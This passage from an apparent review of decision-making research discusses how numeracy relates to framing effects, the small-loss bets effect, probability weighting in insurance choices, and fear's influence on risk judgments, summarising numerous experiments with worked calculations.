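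Experimenters can test the theory by leaving out parts of the gamble that do not affect its expected value. "A one-third chance that 600 people will be saved" has the same expected value with or without "and a two-thirds chance that no people will be saved", but omitting those words leaves no "none" to compare with "some". DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, reports that the framing effect typically disappears when experimenters remove the zero outcome from both versions, and grows when they keep only the zero outcome. A theory in which people only multiply and add cannot explain these changes.

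The same results may instead arise because people prefer good news to mixed news, and mixed news to bad. The description of the safe programme contains only good news in one version (200 saved) and only bad news in the other (400 die), while the description of the gamble always contains both. In an earlier experiment that DeKay ran with Dou, a model based on this idea predicted choices better than fuzzy-trace theory did.

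The corrective view can also be defended in a weaker form. People have to notice an inconsistency to correct it, and Reyna and colleagues agree that they are more likely to notice it when they see both versions of the same problem. In the accountants study, one problem was about a disease and the other about a fine, so few people would have spotted the connection. The Allais choices resemble each other more closely, and the share of people who took the gamble over the certain million rose slightly, from 51% to 58%, when they had already seen the two-gamble choice. The results count against the idea that reflective people routinely rewrite a problem for themselves, but they don't show that such people would keep an inconsistency after somebody pointed it out.

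### Does "200" mean "at least 200"?

David Mandel, a psychologist, argues that the switch may be sensible if people read the numbers as minimums, as they might with exam scores. The version with 200 people saved doesn't mention the other 400, some of whom might also survive, so the safe programme would save more people on average than the gamble. If "400 people will die" also means at least 400, the safe programme is worse than the gamble. People who prefer the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second would then be choosing the better programme both times. Mandel has evidence that people do read the numbers this way. DeKay recounts that when Mandel asked people how they interpreted the numbers, "at least" readings were most common for safe options that left part of the outcome unstated.

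Reyna and colleagues tried to rule this reading out. They told participants that all numbers were exact, and that "$10 for sure" could not mean $9 or $11. This is more explicit than the original problem, in which readers had only to assume "exact scientific estimates" of the consequences, according to *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*. Reyna and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who understood the two versions as equivalent still showed the effect. But people can forget or ignore an instruction, and Reyna and colleagues do not report asking the accountants how they had interpreted the numbers.

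Another solution is to state the whole outcome, for example that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. Most earlier experiments found that the framing effect disappeared when both options were described completely, which supports Mandel. But when DeKay tested this with a larger sample, as part of an experiment with 1,697 American adults, an effect remained. An "at least" reading may therefore contribute to the usual result without fully explaining it. DeKay's finding also counts against fuzzy-trace theory, which predicts no effect when the descriptions are complete.

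### When arithmetic can settle the choice

Numeracy is most useful when one option is better and a calculation reveals it. In *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation explain why more numerate people make better decisions under risk*, researchers gave 80 people choices between a safer and a riskier option with different expected values. More numerate participants chose the option with the higher expected value more often. The benefit has limits, because participants as a whole chose the better option 95% of the time when it was the safer one, but only 48% of the time when it was the riskier one.

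Accountants who did better on the cognitive reflection test were also more likely to choose the higher expected value in Allais's first choice. Of those with full marks, 65% took the gamble over the certain million, compared with 46% of those who scored zero. But 94% of the full-mark group took the riskier option when the certain million was no longer on offer, so a better grasp of the numbers had not removed the appeal of certainty.

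In the disease problem, numeracy offers no such help, because the two programmes have equal expected values and the choice depends on how much risk a person wants to take. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved can work out that 400 will die and still have no numerical reason to prefer either programme. The wording can therefore sway numerate people as much as anyone else.

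## Why does adding a small loss make a bet more attractive to numerate people?

Psychologists have also studied a pair of bets that arithmetic can rank, unlike the options in the disease problem. One bet is worse by a few cents, yet numerate people tend to rate it as more attractive, and they do so more than people who are less numerate.

### The two bets

The plain bet gives the player a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise pays nothing. The small-loss bet is the same, except that a player who doesn't win the $9 loses five cents. The expected value of the plain bet is 7/36 × $9 = $1.75, and that of the small-loss bet is 7/36 × $9 − 29/36 × $0.05, or about $1.71. The plain bet is clearly better even without these calculations, because the small-loss bet never pays more and usually pays less.

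Slovic, Finucane, Peters and MacGregor first published ratings of the bets in 2002. Students at the University of Oregon each rated one bet from 0 (not at all attractive) to 20 (extremely attractive). The plain bet averaged 9.4 and the small-loss bet averaged 14.9, and this difference is the bets effect.

The table gives the average ratings that Bateman and colleagues report for these and similar bets at three universities. Every bet offers a 7/36 chance of winning £9 or $9. Amounts are in pounds and pence at East Anglia and in dollars and cents elsewhere.

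| If the player doesn't win 9 | Expected value | Oregon | East Anglia | Plattsburgh, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins nothing | 1.75 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Loses 0.05 | 1.71 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| Loses 0.25 | 1.55 | 11.7 | 12.6 | not tested |
| Wins 0.05 | 1.79 | not tested | not tested | 11.4 |

Each participant in these experiments rated only one bet, so the inconsistency is between groups and no participant contradicted herself. Someone who gave the small-loss bet a 15 might have given the plain bet a 16.

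### Why $9 is hard to judge

Bateman and colleagues explain the effect with evaluability, a concept from the psychologist Christopher Hsee. A piece of information is evaluable if people can easily turn it into a precise feeling that it is good or bad. Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new. They knew a torn cover was bad, but not whether 10,000 entries was a lot. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, since they could see that the other had only half as many.

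If probabilities are easier to have feelings about than sums of money, ratings of a bet should depend more on the chance of winning than on the prize. Bateman and colleagues tested this with 297 Oregon students, each of whom rated one of 16 bets. Quadrupling the chance of winning, from 7/36 to 28/36, raised the average rating from 6.4 to 14.0. Quadrupling the prize, from $3 to $12, increases the expected value just as much, but raised the average rating only from 9.4 to 10.8. Even a $90 prize made little difference at Plattsburgh, where students gave a 7/36 chance of winning it an average rating of 10.5, lower than the small-loss bet with its $9 prize.

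On this account, people who see the plain bet have no clear feeling about $9, so their rating mostly reflects the poor chance of winning. Adding a five-cent loss gives people something to compare the $9 with. The $9 then looks like a lot of money and can "come alive with feeling", a phrase Bateman and colleagues take from the 2002 paper, so the prize counts for more in the rating.

To test this, 285 students rated a bet and then said how good or bad the $9 was, from −4 to +4. Only 9% of those who had seen the plain bet rated the $9 at +3 or +4, compared with 44% of those who had seen the small-loss bet. In a smaller experiment with 67 students, ratings of the plain bet depended mainly on how much participants liked the chance of winning (a correlation of 0.52), while ratings of the small-loss bet depended mainly on how much they liked the payoffs (0.60). Both groups liked the 7/36 chance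 itself about equally.

### Other explanations

Adding a five-cent loss made the bet more attractive, which is the opposite of what would happen if people formed an overall impression by averaging the bet's good and bad parts. Including the loss should lower the average.

A risk of loss might also make a bet more attractive by making it more exciting. When Bateman and colleagues showed both bets to 44 students at East Anglia, the result reversed, with the plain bet averaging 13.1 and the small-loss bet 9.8. They take this as evidence against excitement, but people who see the bets together may notice that one is worse and rate it lower however exciting they find it. The bet that paid either $9 or five cents is better evidence against this explanation, because it carried no risk of loss and students at Plattsburgh still rated it well above the plain bet.

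The effect could also be an oddity of the 20-point scale. To check this, the experimenters asked 201 students to draw a circle, larger if the bet seemed more attractive. The students drew larger circles for the small-loss bet. The experimenters also gave people a choice between one of the bets and a certain sum. In Oregon, 33% preferred the plain bet to a certain $2, while 61% preferred the small-loss bet. Adults in Aberdeen made similar choices when the certain sum was £2 (42% and 63%). But when the sum was $4 or £4, the differences were only a few percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

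The effect persisted when the bets were real. In another experiment, people rated 13 items, including the two bets, a box of Belgian chocolates and some cornflakes. They knew that the experimenters would pick two items at random and give them whichever they had rated higher. The ratings of the bets were almost the same as in the experiments with imaginary money.

### Who shows the effect?

In the fourth of their 2006 experiments, Peters and colleagues tested whether the bets effect depends on numeracy. They expected numerate people to be more likely to compare $9 with five cents, and therefore to feel better about the $9. Consistent with this, adding the small loss raised ratings among the more numerate, while the less numerate gave much the same ratings with or without it. Differences in intelligence did not explain the result, at least as far as SAT scores measure intelligence.

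Peters and colleagues also tested whether feelings about the $9 could explain the higher ratings. If the small loss works only by making the $9 feel better, people who feel equally good about the $9 should rate the two bets alike. Controlling for these feelings reduced the effect of the loss but didn't remove it, which statisticians call partial mediation. This is limited evidence that the feelings raised the ratings, because the experimenters manipulated the loss but not the feelings, and someone who likes a bet for another reason may also report liking the prize.

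Zhu and Feldman found the same result when they repeated the experiment. Partial eta squared for the interaction between numeracy and the small loss was 0.02 (90% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), about twice the estimate for exam scores. An interaction of 0.02 would mean that the small loss raised the more numerate group's average rating by about three points more than the less numerate group's, if the groups were equal in size and ratings within each had a standard deviation of five points, close to the spread in the Plattsburgh experiment. That difference is noticeable on a 20-point scale.

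Zhu and Feldman's results on confidence fit the evaluability account less well. If a small loss gives numerate people a clearer feeling about $9, it might also make them more confident in their rating. But numeracy was associated with slightly higher confidence only for the bet without a loss (a correlation of 0.10).

As in the survey about the debt limit, some of the difference between numeracy groups may come from less numerate people who answered at random.

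### Accountants and actuaries

Peters, Fennema and Tiede (2018), in *The loss‐bet paradox*, tested whether students show the effect because they have little experience with money and odds by studying two groups of professionals. The first was 58 certified public accountants at a training conference, who averaged 32.5 years in the field and 11.2 out of 14 on a numeracy test. Those who rated the small-loss bet gave it an average of 10.5, and those who rated the plain bet gave it 7.4, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

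The experiment had too few accountants to test whether the more numerate ones showed a larger effect, and barely enough to detect the effect at all. Peters, Fennema and Tiede estimate that an experiment with highly numerate people needs between 24 and 76 participants per bet, depending on how strong the effect is, and they had about 29. They describe the accountants as at least as biased as earlier participants, but the accountants' gap of 3.1 points is smaller than the 5.5 points in the original Oregon experiment. A safer conclusion is that long experience with money probably doesn't prevent the effect.

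The more numerate accountants also rated both bets higher, with an average of 10.5 compared with 7.3 for the less numerate. Comparing the win with a five-cent loss can't explain their higher rating of the plain bet, which has no loss. Perhaps they noticed that either bet would be worth more than $1.70 on average and cost nothing to play.

The other group was 80 members of the Society of Actuaries, who price risks for insurers and pension funds and had an average of 16.6 years of experience. They too found the bet more attractive, and felt better about the $9, when it included a small loss. Actuaries are very likely to be numerate, but the experiment didn't measure their numeracy and had no less numerate group for comparison.

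Of the actuaries who saw the small-loss bet, 27% wrote numbers in the margins of their questionnaires, compared with 10% of those who saw the plain bet. Many of the notes looked like the start of an expected-value calculation, though few people finished one. In the plain-bet group, 10% instead asked how much it cost to play, while nobody in the other group did. Peters, Fennema and Tiede suggest that the actuaries who asked were looking for something to compare the $9 with. That is plausible, but the group had only about 40 people, so about four of them asked.

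### Noticing numbers or comparing them

Numerate people could rate the small-loss bet more highly because they pay more attention to the amounts, or because they do something with them, such as compare them. Peters, Fennema and Tiede tried to separate these explanations in an online experiment with 605 people. Some saw one of the original bets. Others saw a version of the small-loss bet that drew attention to an amount, either by printing the $9 or the five cents in larger type or by putting the loss first. A final group had to answer the question "How much bigger is the $9 win than the 5¢ loss?" before rating the bet.

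The experimenters found no sign that larger type made less numerate people respond as numerate people do, which suggests that attention alone isn't enough. But answering the question raised ratings among both the more and the less numerate. So less numerate people can make the comparison but often don't think of it, and some numerate people don't think of it either.

This is the most direct evidence that comparing the amounts makes the bet more attractive, but the question may have done more than prompt a comparison. Its wording indicates that the win is bigger and prompts participants to consider by how much (180 times). Some may have taken this as a hint that the experimenters thought the bet was good. A question that prompted a less favorable comparison would have helped to rule this out.

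Participants also wrote down what they had been thinking about. Few mentioned comparing $9 with five cents, but numerate people were about twice as likely to do so. They were also more likely to mention a calculation. Ratings were about 1.4 points higher for each comparison a participant mentioned and about 1.6 points higher for each calculation. Merely mentioning an amount, or calling it good or bad, did not predict higher ratings. However, people may not know or remember how they reached a rating, and some may have thought of their reasons afterwards.

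In their last experiment, Peters, Fennema and Tiede asked some of their 458 online participants to imagine what they would do with the $9 before rating a bet. They predicted that this would weaken the effect, because numerate people might then compare the $9 with the price of lunch, which would make it seem small whichever bet they saw. But numerate people still rated the small-loss bet more highly. Less numerate people gave an average rating across the two bets of 8.5 with the instruction and 7.1 without it, though this difference may have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that numerate people have a lasting inclination to work with whatever numbers are in front of them, and that scores on tests of vocabulary and visual reasoning do not explain it.

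### Attractive compared with what?

In *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets*, McKenzie and Sher (2020) argue that the small loss changes how people read the rating scale. People can't say whether a bet deserves a 9 or a 15 without some idea of what other bets are like. Similarly, they may describe a 5-foot-7 woman as tall and a 5-foot-7 man as short, because they compare her with women and him with men.

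The plain bet has no possible loss, so it brings to mind other bets in which people can only win. Among those, a bet that usually pays nothing is mediocre. The small-loss bet brings to mind bets in which people can lose, and among those, one that risks only five cents is excellent. Two people could therefore value the bets equally and still rate them differently, without either making a mistake.

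McKenzie and Sher tested this by changing a single word. Some of their 308 students read that they would otherwise "win $0.00" and others that they would "lose $0.00". These are the same bet, and neither wording gives people a new amount to compare with $9, but the first averaged 8.1 and the second 14.1. The small-loss bet averaged 10.9. Bateman and colleagues had already found a similar difference, which they attributed to the more positive tone of "lose nothing". McKenzie and Sher can explain it the same way they explain the effect of the five-cent loss, because the word "lose" is enough to bring losing bets to mind.

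They also replaced the chance of winning $9 with a chance of losing it. If five cents make $9 feel larger, adding a five-cent loss should make losing $9 feel worse and lower the bet's rating. Instead, the average rating rose from −6.5 to −2.4 on a scale from −10 to +10. It is not obvious how the evaluability account could explain this result.

In another experiment, students rated the "win $0.00" or "lose $0.00" version, then made up one bet they would rate very low and one they would rate very high. Among those who had read "lose", 86% included a possible loss in at least one of their two bets, compared with 49% of those who had read "win". The wording had therefore changed which bets they thought the scale covered.

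If the small loss affects only how people use the scale, it should matter less when there is no scale. After excluding five people who offered more than the $9 prize, McKenzie and Sher found that people would pay about the same to play either bet, $2.80 for the plain one and $2.84 for the one with the small loss. This is weaker evidence against evaluability than it seems, because Bateman and colleagues had predicted little or no difference in price. They reasoned that people would start from the $9 prize in both cases and adjust downwards.

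Choices are a better test than ratings, and the results are mixed. In two of McKenzie and Sher's experiments, adding the small loss raised the share of people who preferred the bet to a certain $2 from 33% to 45% and from 44% to 49%, but neither increase was statistically significant. They did find a significant increase in a later experiment, where the certain sum was $3. The small loss probably makes some people value the bet more, but by much less than the ratings suggest.

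McKenzie and Sher did not compare more and less numerate people, so their account doesn't yet explain why numeracy matters. Numerate people may be quicker to think of other bets to compare the $9 with, just as they seem quicker to compare it with the five-cent loss.

### Can calculation produce a feeling?

The bets effect suggests that calculation can produce feelings as well as check them. If Peters and colleagues are right, a numerate person feels better about the $9 because she has compared it with the five-cent loss, and that feeling raises her rating of the bet. This is hard to reconcile with the corrective version of dual-process theory, which doesn't allow for deliberation that creates a feeling. It fits better with theories in which deliberation and feeling continually influence each other.

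Fuzzy-trace theory explains the same ratings differently. People experienced with numbers may see the gist of the small-loss bet, a lot to win and almost nothing to lose, without deliberate comparison. Both explanations predict that numerate people will feel better about the $9 and rate the bet more highly. Peters, Fennema and Tiede think their online results favour deliberation, because the comparison question raised ratings even among the less numerate and ratings were higher among people who reported calculating. But they accept that calculating could itself leave people with a gist, which would make the two explanations hard to tell apart.

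McKenzie and Sher's objection also applies to the main evidence that the small loss changes feelings, which is that people rate the $9 as better when they see it next to the five-cent loss. The question "How good or bad is $9?" needs a standard of comparison, and people who have just read about five cents may use that amount to interpret the scale without feeling any differently about the money. So the evidence that comparing numbers raises ratings is stronger than the evidence that it does so through feeling.

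A survey of 5,525 American adults suggests that similar comparisons may affect how people judge their incomes. More numerate people were less satisfied with their incomes than less numerate people when those incomes were low, and more satisfied when they were high. We would expect this if numerate people compared their pay with other people's more often, although the survey didn't observe them doing so. The survey also relied on ratings of satisfaction, so there is the same uncertainty about what the scale means.

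Other inconsistencies besides the bets effect are also more common among numerate people. *Decision paradoxes motivating prospect theory* describes an attempt to repeat Kahneman and Tversky's classic choice problems with about 1,800 people. Many of the paradoxes did not reappear, but participants with higher numeracy showed them more often.

Neither the bets nor these choice problems required anyone to estimate a probability. The experimenters gave people the 7/36 chance of winning and asked how attractive the bet was. People could have rated the small-loss bet too highly while understanding that they would probably lose five cents. Someone estimating the chance of human extinction has to come up with the probability herself, and the effect found with the bets doesn't show whether a numerate person's feelings would make that estimate higher, lower or less accurate.

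## Does numeracy keep fear in proportion to probability?

Both bets in those experiments offered the same 7/36 chance of winning. Experimenters have to vary the probability to find out whether people respond sensibly to it. If someone's chance of losing €500 rises from 1% to 10%, her expected loss rises from €5 to €50, and she should be willing to pay about ten times as much to insure against it. Her fear may not rise as much, because the loss is as easy to imagine at 1% as at 10%.

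In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that people respond less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, 40 people imagined choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of the 20 who were certain to get whatever they chose, 7 preferred the kiss, compared with 14 of the 20 who had only a 1% chance of getting it. Both prizes were 100 times less likely for the second group, so preferences shouldn't have differed, but the kiss seems to have kept more of its appeal.

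This result did not replicate. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% preferring the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, lists no other attempt. The failure leaves little reason to believe the original result, which came from 20 people per group, but the experiment tested only one pair of prizes and two probabilities.

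Other experiments support the general idea. In *Money does not stink*, researchers found out how much participants would pay to avoid an unpleasant smell, then had them gamble with either the smell or that amount of money at stake. The smells and the monetary losses were real, and participants were less sensitive to probability when gambling with smells. The researchers had matched the losses, so the smells were not simply worse than losing the money. But people can multiply a sum of money by a probability, which they can't do with a smell, so feeling may not fully explain the difference.

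*Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (2022) reports a similar pattern in judgments of risk. In two studies, 85 and 100 people read identical statistics about two events, one more upsetting than the other. They rated the upsetting event as riskier, and their ratings of it changed less as the stated risk changed. However, their prior beliefs about the events also predicted these differences, so dread was not necessarily the cause.

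### How much weight does a 1% risk get?

Experimenters can estimate a decision weight from what people will pay for insurance. Suppose a camera is worth €500 and its owner has a 1% chance of losing it. If she would pay up to €40 for full cover, she is acting as if the chance were 8%, because 8% of €500 is €40. The weight describes her choice rather than her belief, since she may know that the chance is 1%. It may also include an extra amount she would pay for peace of mind.

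People typically give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Psychologists often describe the pattern with this formula, in which p is the stated probability and w(p) is its weight:

w(p) = d·p^g / (d·p^g + (1−p)^g)

If g and d are both 1, every weight equals the stated probability. Lowering g makes the weights more alike, so small probabilities gain weight and large ones lose it. On a graph, this turns the straight line into a curve shaped like a backwards S. If g fell to 0, a 1% risk and a 99% risk would have the same weight. Changing d raises or lowers the whole curve. A 50% risk has a weight of 50% when d is 1 and 67% when d is 2, whatever the value of g.

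A strong feeling could therefore raise what people pay at every probability, or make what they pay depend less on the probability. An experiment by Hsee and Kunreuther, described in Fulawka and Traczyk's *Influence of negative affect on the shape of the probability weighting function* (2014), illustrates the first possibility. Participants imagined buying two $200 vases that would arrive in the same package, so that if one broke, both would. They could insure the vase they loved for $12 or the one they didn't care about for $10, and either policy paid $200. More than 60% chose the $12 policy, although the extra $2 increased neither the chance nor the size of a payout.

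Rottenstreich and Hsee's hypothesis concerns the second possibility, a lower g. In *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function* (2020), Schley, Chan and colleagues offer an explanation for the curve that doesn't rely on feelings. They argue that people sort events into "not happening", "a chance" and "happening". A rise from 0% to 1% moves an event into a new category, while a rise from 1% to 10% keeps it in the same one. This could explain why people overweight small probabilities even when only money is at stake, but it doesn't obviously explain why the curve would change with people's feelings about the outcome.

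### Insuring a cherished camera

In *Feeling the numbers*, Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero (2014) looked for such a change. Participants imagined owning a €500 camera, said how much they would pay to insure it at various probabilities of loss, and rated their feelings, including fear and hope. Some read a neutral description of the camera and others read one that gave it sentimental value. Another group read the sentimental description and then thought about how they would cope with the loss and what good might come of it, which psychologists call reappraisal.

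Participants overweighted small probabilities more when the camera had sentimental value, and differences in fear statistically accounted for this. This effect disappeared after reappraisal. People's decisions then reflected hope as well as fear, and came closer to standard models of rational choice, especially among the more numerate. The reappraisal result is better evidence that feelings matter than the fear ratings alone, because the experimenters tried to change people's feelings. But the exercise may also have made the camera seem less valuable or given people longer to think.

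The weights of more numerate participants were also closer to the stated probabilities. Traczyk and colleagues report that these participants' ratings of fear and hope varied more from one probability to another, whichever description they had read. People whose ratings varied more were also more sensitive to probability when they set their prices. This suggests that numerate people have more precise feelings about probabilities, and that these feelings help them.

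The fear ratings could also be a by-product of arithmetic. Someone who notices that 50% is fifty times 1% may, for that reason, both set very different prices for the two risks and rate her fear of them very differently. The experimenters did not manipulate how finely people's feelings varied, so they could not tell whether feelings guided the prices or only accompanied them.

Petrova, Traczyk and Garcia-Retamero (2019), in *What shapes the probability weighting function?*, followed this up with two larger experiments. In the first, with 467 people, they measured numeracy and symbolic-number mapping, which is how accurately people match written numbers to the quantities they stand for. People who mapped numbers more accurately reported more finely graded emotions and had straighter weighting curves. But they were also the only ones whose weights changed as expected when the outcome was more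 emotional, so their skill with numbers did not make them immune to the emotional description. Perhaps the less accurate group already responded so little to probability that stronger feelings could hardly reduce their response further.

In the second experiment, with 417 people, making the outcome more emotional had no effect, but changing how the probability was presented did. Participants' weights were closer to the stated probabilities when they saw a visual aid, or when they read that one person wins and 99 do not, instead of only that one person wins. Instructions to concentrate on the probability had also helped in the first experiment. Petrova and colleagues conclude that people distort probabilities partly because they can't turn the numbers into suitable feelings. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that people use a probability more when they understand it or are looking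 at it.

### Fear from an unrelated source

People insuring a cherished camera fear losing it. In 2016, Traczyk and Fulawka tested whether fear unrelated to the loss has a similar effect. Participants searched for a target in a rapid series of pictures, the rest of which were either neutral or frightening. They also said how much they would pay to insure a voucher worth 500 Polish złoty at nine probabilities of loss, from 1% to 99%.

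Traczyk and Fulawka fitted the weighting formula to the median prices. They found that g was 0.601 after neutral pictures and 0.517 after frightening ones, while d was 0.983 after neutral pictures and 0.967 after frightening ones. The difference in g was well outside the margin of error and the difference in d was not, so fear seems to have flattened the curve without moving it up or down.

After frightening pictures, a 1% risk has a weight of about 8%. Here d·p^g is 0.967 × 0.01^0.517, or about 0.089, and (1−p)^g is 0.99^0.517, or about 0.995, so the weight is 0.089 / (0.089 + 0.995). The table gives the weights for other probabilities.

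| Stated probability of loss | Weight after neutral pictures | Weight after frightening pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 8% |
| 10% | 21% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 49% |
| 90% | 79% | 75% |
| 99% | 94% | 91% |

At a 1% risk, the expected loss is 5 złoty. The weights imply that people would pay about 29 złoty for insurance after neutral pictures and 41 after frightening ones. So they would pay about 24 złoty more than the expected loss even after neutral pictures, and unrelated fear added about 12 more.

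Traczyk and colleagues report that the pictures reduced sensitivity to probability only among less numerate participants. Specifically, participants' feelings about the envelope containing the voucher were significantly related to how much they distorted the probabilities only if they had answered at most one of the four Berlin questions correctly. This is what we would expect if numerate people were better at setting aside feelings irrelevant to the decision. But the estimated effect of the pictures through these feelings was barely distinguishable from zero.

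Fulawka and Traczyk's smaller 2014 experiment changed the curve differently. In it, 31 people repeatedly saw one envelope alongside frightening words and pictures and another alongside neutral ones, then said what they would pay to insure each. The frightening associations lowered d and left g about the same. The associations were weak, since the average ratings of the two envelopes were 0.13 and 0.42 on a scale from −4 to +4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both experiments suggest that irrelevant feelings distort weights more among the less numerate, but they come from the same two researchers, and the distortion differed between them.

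*Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices* reports evidence that people weight the chances of winning more optimistically when they are happy. This suggests that feelings unrelated to a decision can affect how people weight probabilities, but it doesn't show whether numeracy protects against that effect.

Careless answers could partly explain why less numerate people have flatter curves. If everyone in a group would pay 5 złoty to cover a 1% risk, but one answer in ten is a random amount between 0 and 500, the average price would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 250 = 29.5 złoty. That looks like a weight of about 6%, even though nobody overweighted the risk. Traczyk and Fulawka's use of medians protects their fitted curves from a few such answers, but not every comparison between more and less numerate people has this protection.

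*Consistency in probability processing as a function of affective context and numeracy* (Traczyk, Fulawka and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly bet on gains or losses with stated probabilities. The researchers measured how much each person's bets varied when the probability was the same. More numerate people were more consistent, and people in general were less consistent in more emotional situations. Consistent people also earned more, even if their betting strategy was not the best. Numeracy may therefore help people partly by making their responses to a probability steadier, whether or not it makes their feelings more precise.

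### Does fear make numerate people look harder?

People in the insurance experiments read the probabilities, but participants in two 2018 experiments by Traczyk and colleagues had to learn about the risks by trial. They saw nine pairs of boxes on a screen, one pair at a time, with a different set of payoffs hidden in each box. They could draw from either box as often as they liked before choosing one. The researchers expected incidental fear to affect how often people with lower numeracy drew, and integral fear to make people with higher numeracy draw more often.

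The first experiment, with 118 people, did not support the prediction about incidental fear. People drew 13 times per pair on average, and those who had recalled frightening events drew about four fewer times than those who had recalled happy ones. This difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.089) and did not depend on numeracy. The frightened group also chose the box that had paid more on average in their own draws slightly less often. There was no neutral group, so happiness could have caused these differences as easily as fear.

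In the second experiment, 89 people drew from the same payoffs. Some imagined having a lethal disease and choosing between drugs that could lengthen or shorten their lives, while the others imagined choosing investments for a company. The medical story was more frightening, and it increased the number of draws only among people who answered three or four of the Berlin questions correctly. Their fear was relevant to the decision, and they seem to have responded sensibly by gathering more information.

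However, only 18 people scored that high, probably about nine in each condition. The number of draws also varied widely between people, with an average of 22 and a standard deviation of 32. One or two very persistent people could have produced much of the result, and the statistical evidence for it was weak (p = 0.044).

The extra searching did not lead to choices with higher expected value. Participants picked the better box in about 4.5 of the nine pairs, no better than chance. This was partly because the boxes in each pair had similar expected values. In one pair, the first box gave a 2.5% chance of 32 and the second a 25% chance of 3, so their expected values were 0.80 and 0.75. Someone who sampled the first box 11 times would have about a 76% chance of never seeing the 32, so even a careful searcher could have good reason to prefer the second box.

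People who made more draws were more likely to choose the box that had paid better in those draws. But in the second experiment, neither numeracy nor the medical story significantly improved choices by that standard. The evidence that fear helps numerate people is therefore limited to the effort they put in.

More numerate people may demand more evidence even when they aren't afraid. They drew more often in both experiments. *Attentional dynamics of evidence accumulation explain why more numerate people make better decisions under risk* likewise reports that they required more evidence before choosing when the riskier option was the better one. They also made better choices in that experiment, unlike in the drug task.

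### Strong fear and proportionate fear

These experiments are easier to interpret if we separate how strong a feeling is from how well it follows the probability. Suppose someone rates her fear on a scale from 1 to 7 at a 1%, a 10% and a 50% chance of losing something. For her bicycle she answers 1, 2 and 3, and for her home 3, 5 and 7. She is more afraid of losing her home at every probability, which is reasonable because she has more to lose. Her fear rises with the probability in both cases.

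A person can therefore feel strongly about an outcome and still respond correctly to its probability. In Petrova, van der Pligt and Garcia-Retamero's study, the more numerate participants' fear and hope changed more as the probability changed, even when the camera had sentimental value, so they were not simply calmer than the others.

Fear ratings on a scale that stops at 7 can't stay in exact proportion to probability. Somebody who answers 2 at a 1% risk would need to answer 20 at a 10% risk for her rating to rise tenfold with the probability. Researchers can check whether the ratings rise with the probability and how clearly they distinguish one level from another, but there is no correct amount of fear for a 1% risk.

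People with a better sense of probability may also not base their decisions on it. Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, gave 143 psychology students statistics on breast cancer, which affected 4 in 100 women over 50, and high blood pressure, which affected 20 in 100 women over 40. The students correctly rated high blood pressure as more likely. But they recommended a mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer, more strongly than a low-salt diet (an average of 7.3 versus 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 8).

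This preference is not a mistake in itself, because the students also thought cancer was more severe. Judged severity predicted how strongly they recommended both the diet and the mammogram, along with the estimated likelihood of the disease for the diet and worry for the mammogram. Less numerate students thought breast cancer was more likely than more numerate students did, and in one version of the task they also worried about it more, yet both groups made similar recommendations. One reason may be that almost everybody strongly recommended the mammogram, which left little room for numeracy or probability to make a difference.

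### A questionnaire for feelings about risk

Experimenters often measure feelings about risks with one or two questions of their own, which makes their results hard to compare. *Measuring feelings about choices and risks* (Petrova, Cokely and colleagues, 2022) introduced a short standard questionnaire, the Berlin Emotional Responses to Risk Instrument. After reading about a risk, people rate how assured, hopeful, relieved, anxious, afraid and worried they feel, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Averaging the first three ratings gives a positive score, and averaging the last three gives a negative one.

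The questions are about anticipatory feelings, which people have while they are deciding, such as a patient's worry as she reads about an operation. If she expects to regret the operation later, that regret is an anticipated feeling, which she may not have now. The instrument is also narrower than a general mood questionnaire, because information about a risk is likely to produce its six emotions directly.

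Petrova, Cokely and colleagues tested a six-emotion scale in seven studies with 2,120 adults in the United States, Spain and Poland. In the first, 256 American men read that screening did not reduce deaths from prostate cancer and could lead to unnecessary treatment. The men rated 14 emotions, from which the researchers chose the six for the scale. These six items were reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 for the negative score and 0.81 for the positive one.

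The two scores were not correlated. Men with higher negative scores thought their risk of cancer was greater and were more inclined to look for further information. Men with higher positive scores saw more benefit in screening and were more inclined to have it. A single scale from bad to good would have hidden this difference. Across the studies, the separate scores generally explained people's choices better than an overall score did.

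Later studies during the Ebola epidemic and the COVID-19 pandemic found that the scores responded to small changes in how a message described a risk. In another study, people's scores remained stable over two weeks. The instrument can therefore detect changes in feeling and is stable enough to use.

A high negative score at one probability shows that a person is worried, but not whether her worry is in proportion to the probability. To find that out, researchers would need her scores for the same outcome at several probabilities.

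## Does numeracy make people's own probability estimates more accurate?

In most of the framing, betting and insurance experiments, participants read a number and then rated or chose something. A forecaster has to produce the number herself from evidence, and arithmetic is only part of that work.

Suppose a numerate forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a government will fall within a year, and one of its ministers has just resigned. She judges that about 10 in 100 similar governments fall within a year, and that a minister resigns in 40% of those that fall and 20% of those that survive. A minister therefore resigns in 4 of the 10 governments that fall and 18 of the 90 that survive, so her estimate is 4 in 22, or about 18%. A numerate person is more likely to get this calculation right. But the answer also depends on which governments count as similar and how strongly a resignation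 predicts a fall, which are questions about politics. An equally numerate forecaster who uses the same resignation rates but thinks that 30 in 100 such governments fall will get about 46%.

### Geography questions in Uppsala

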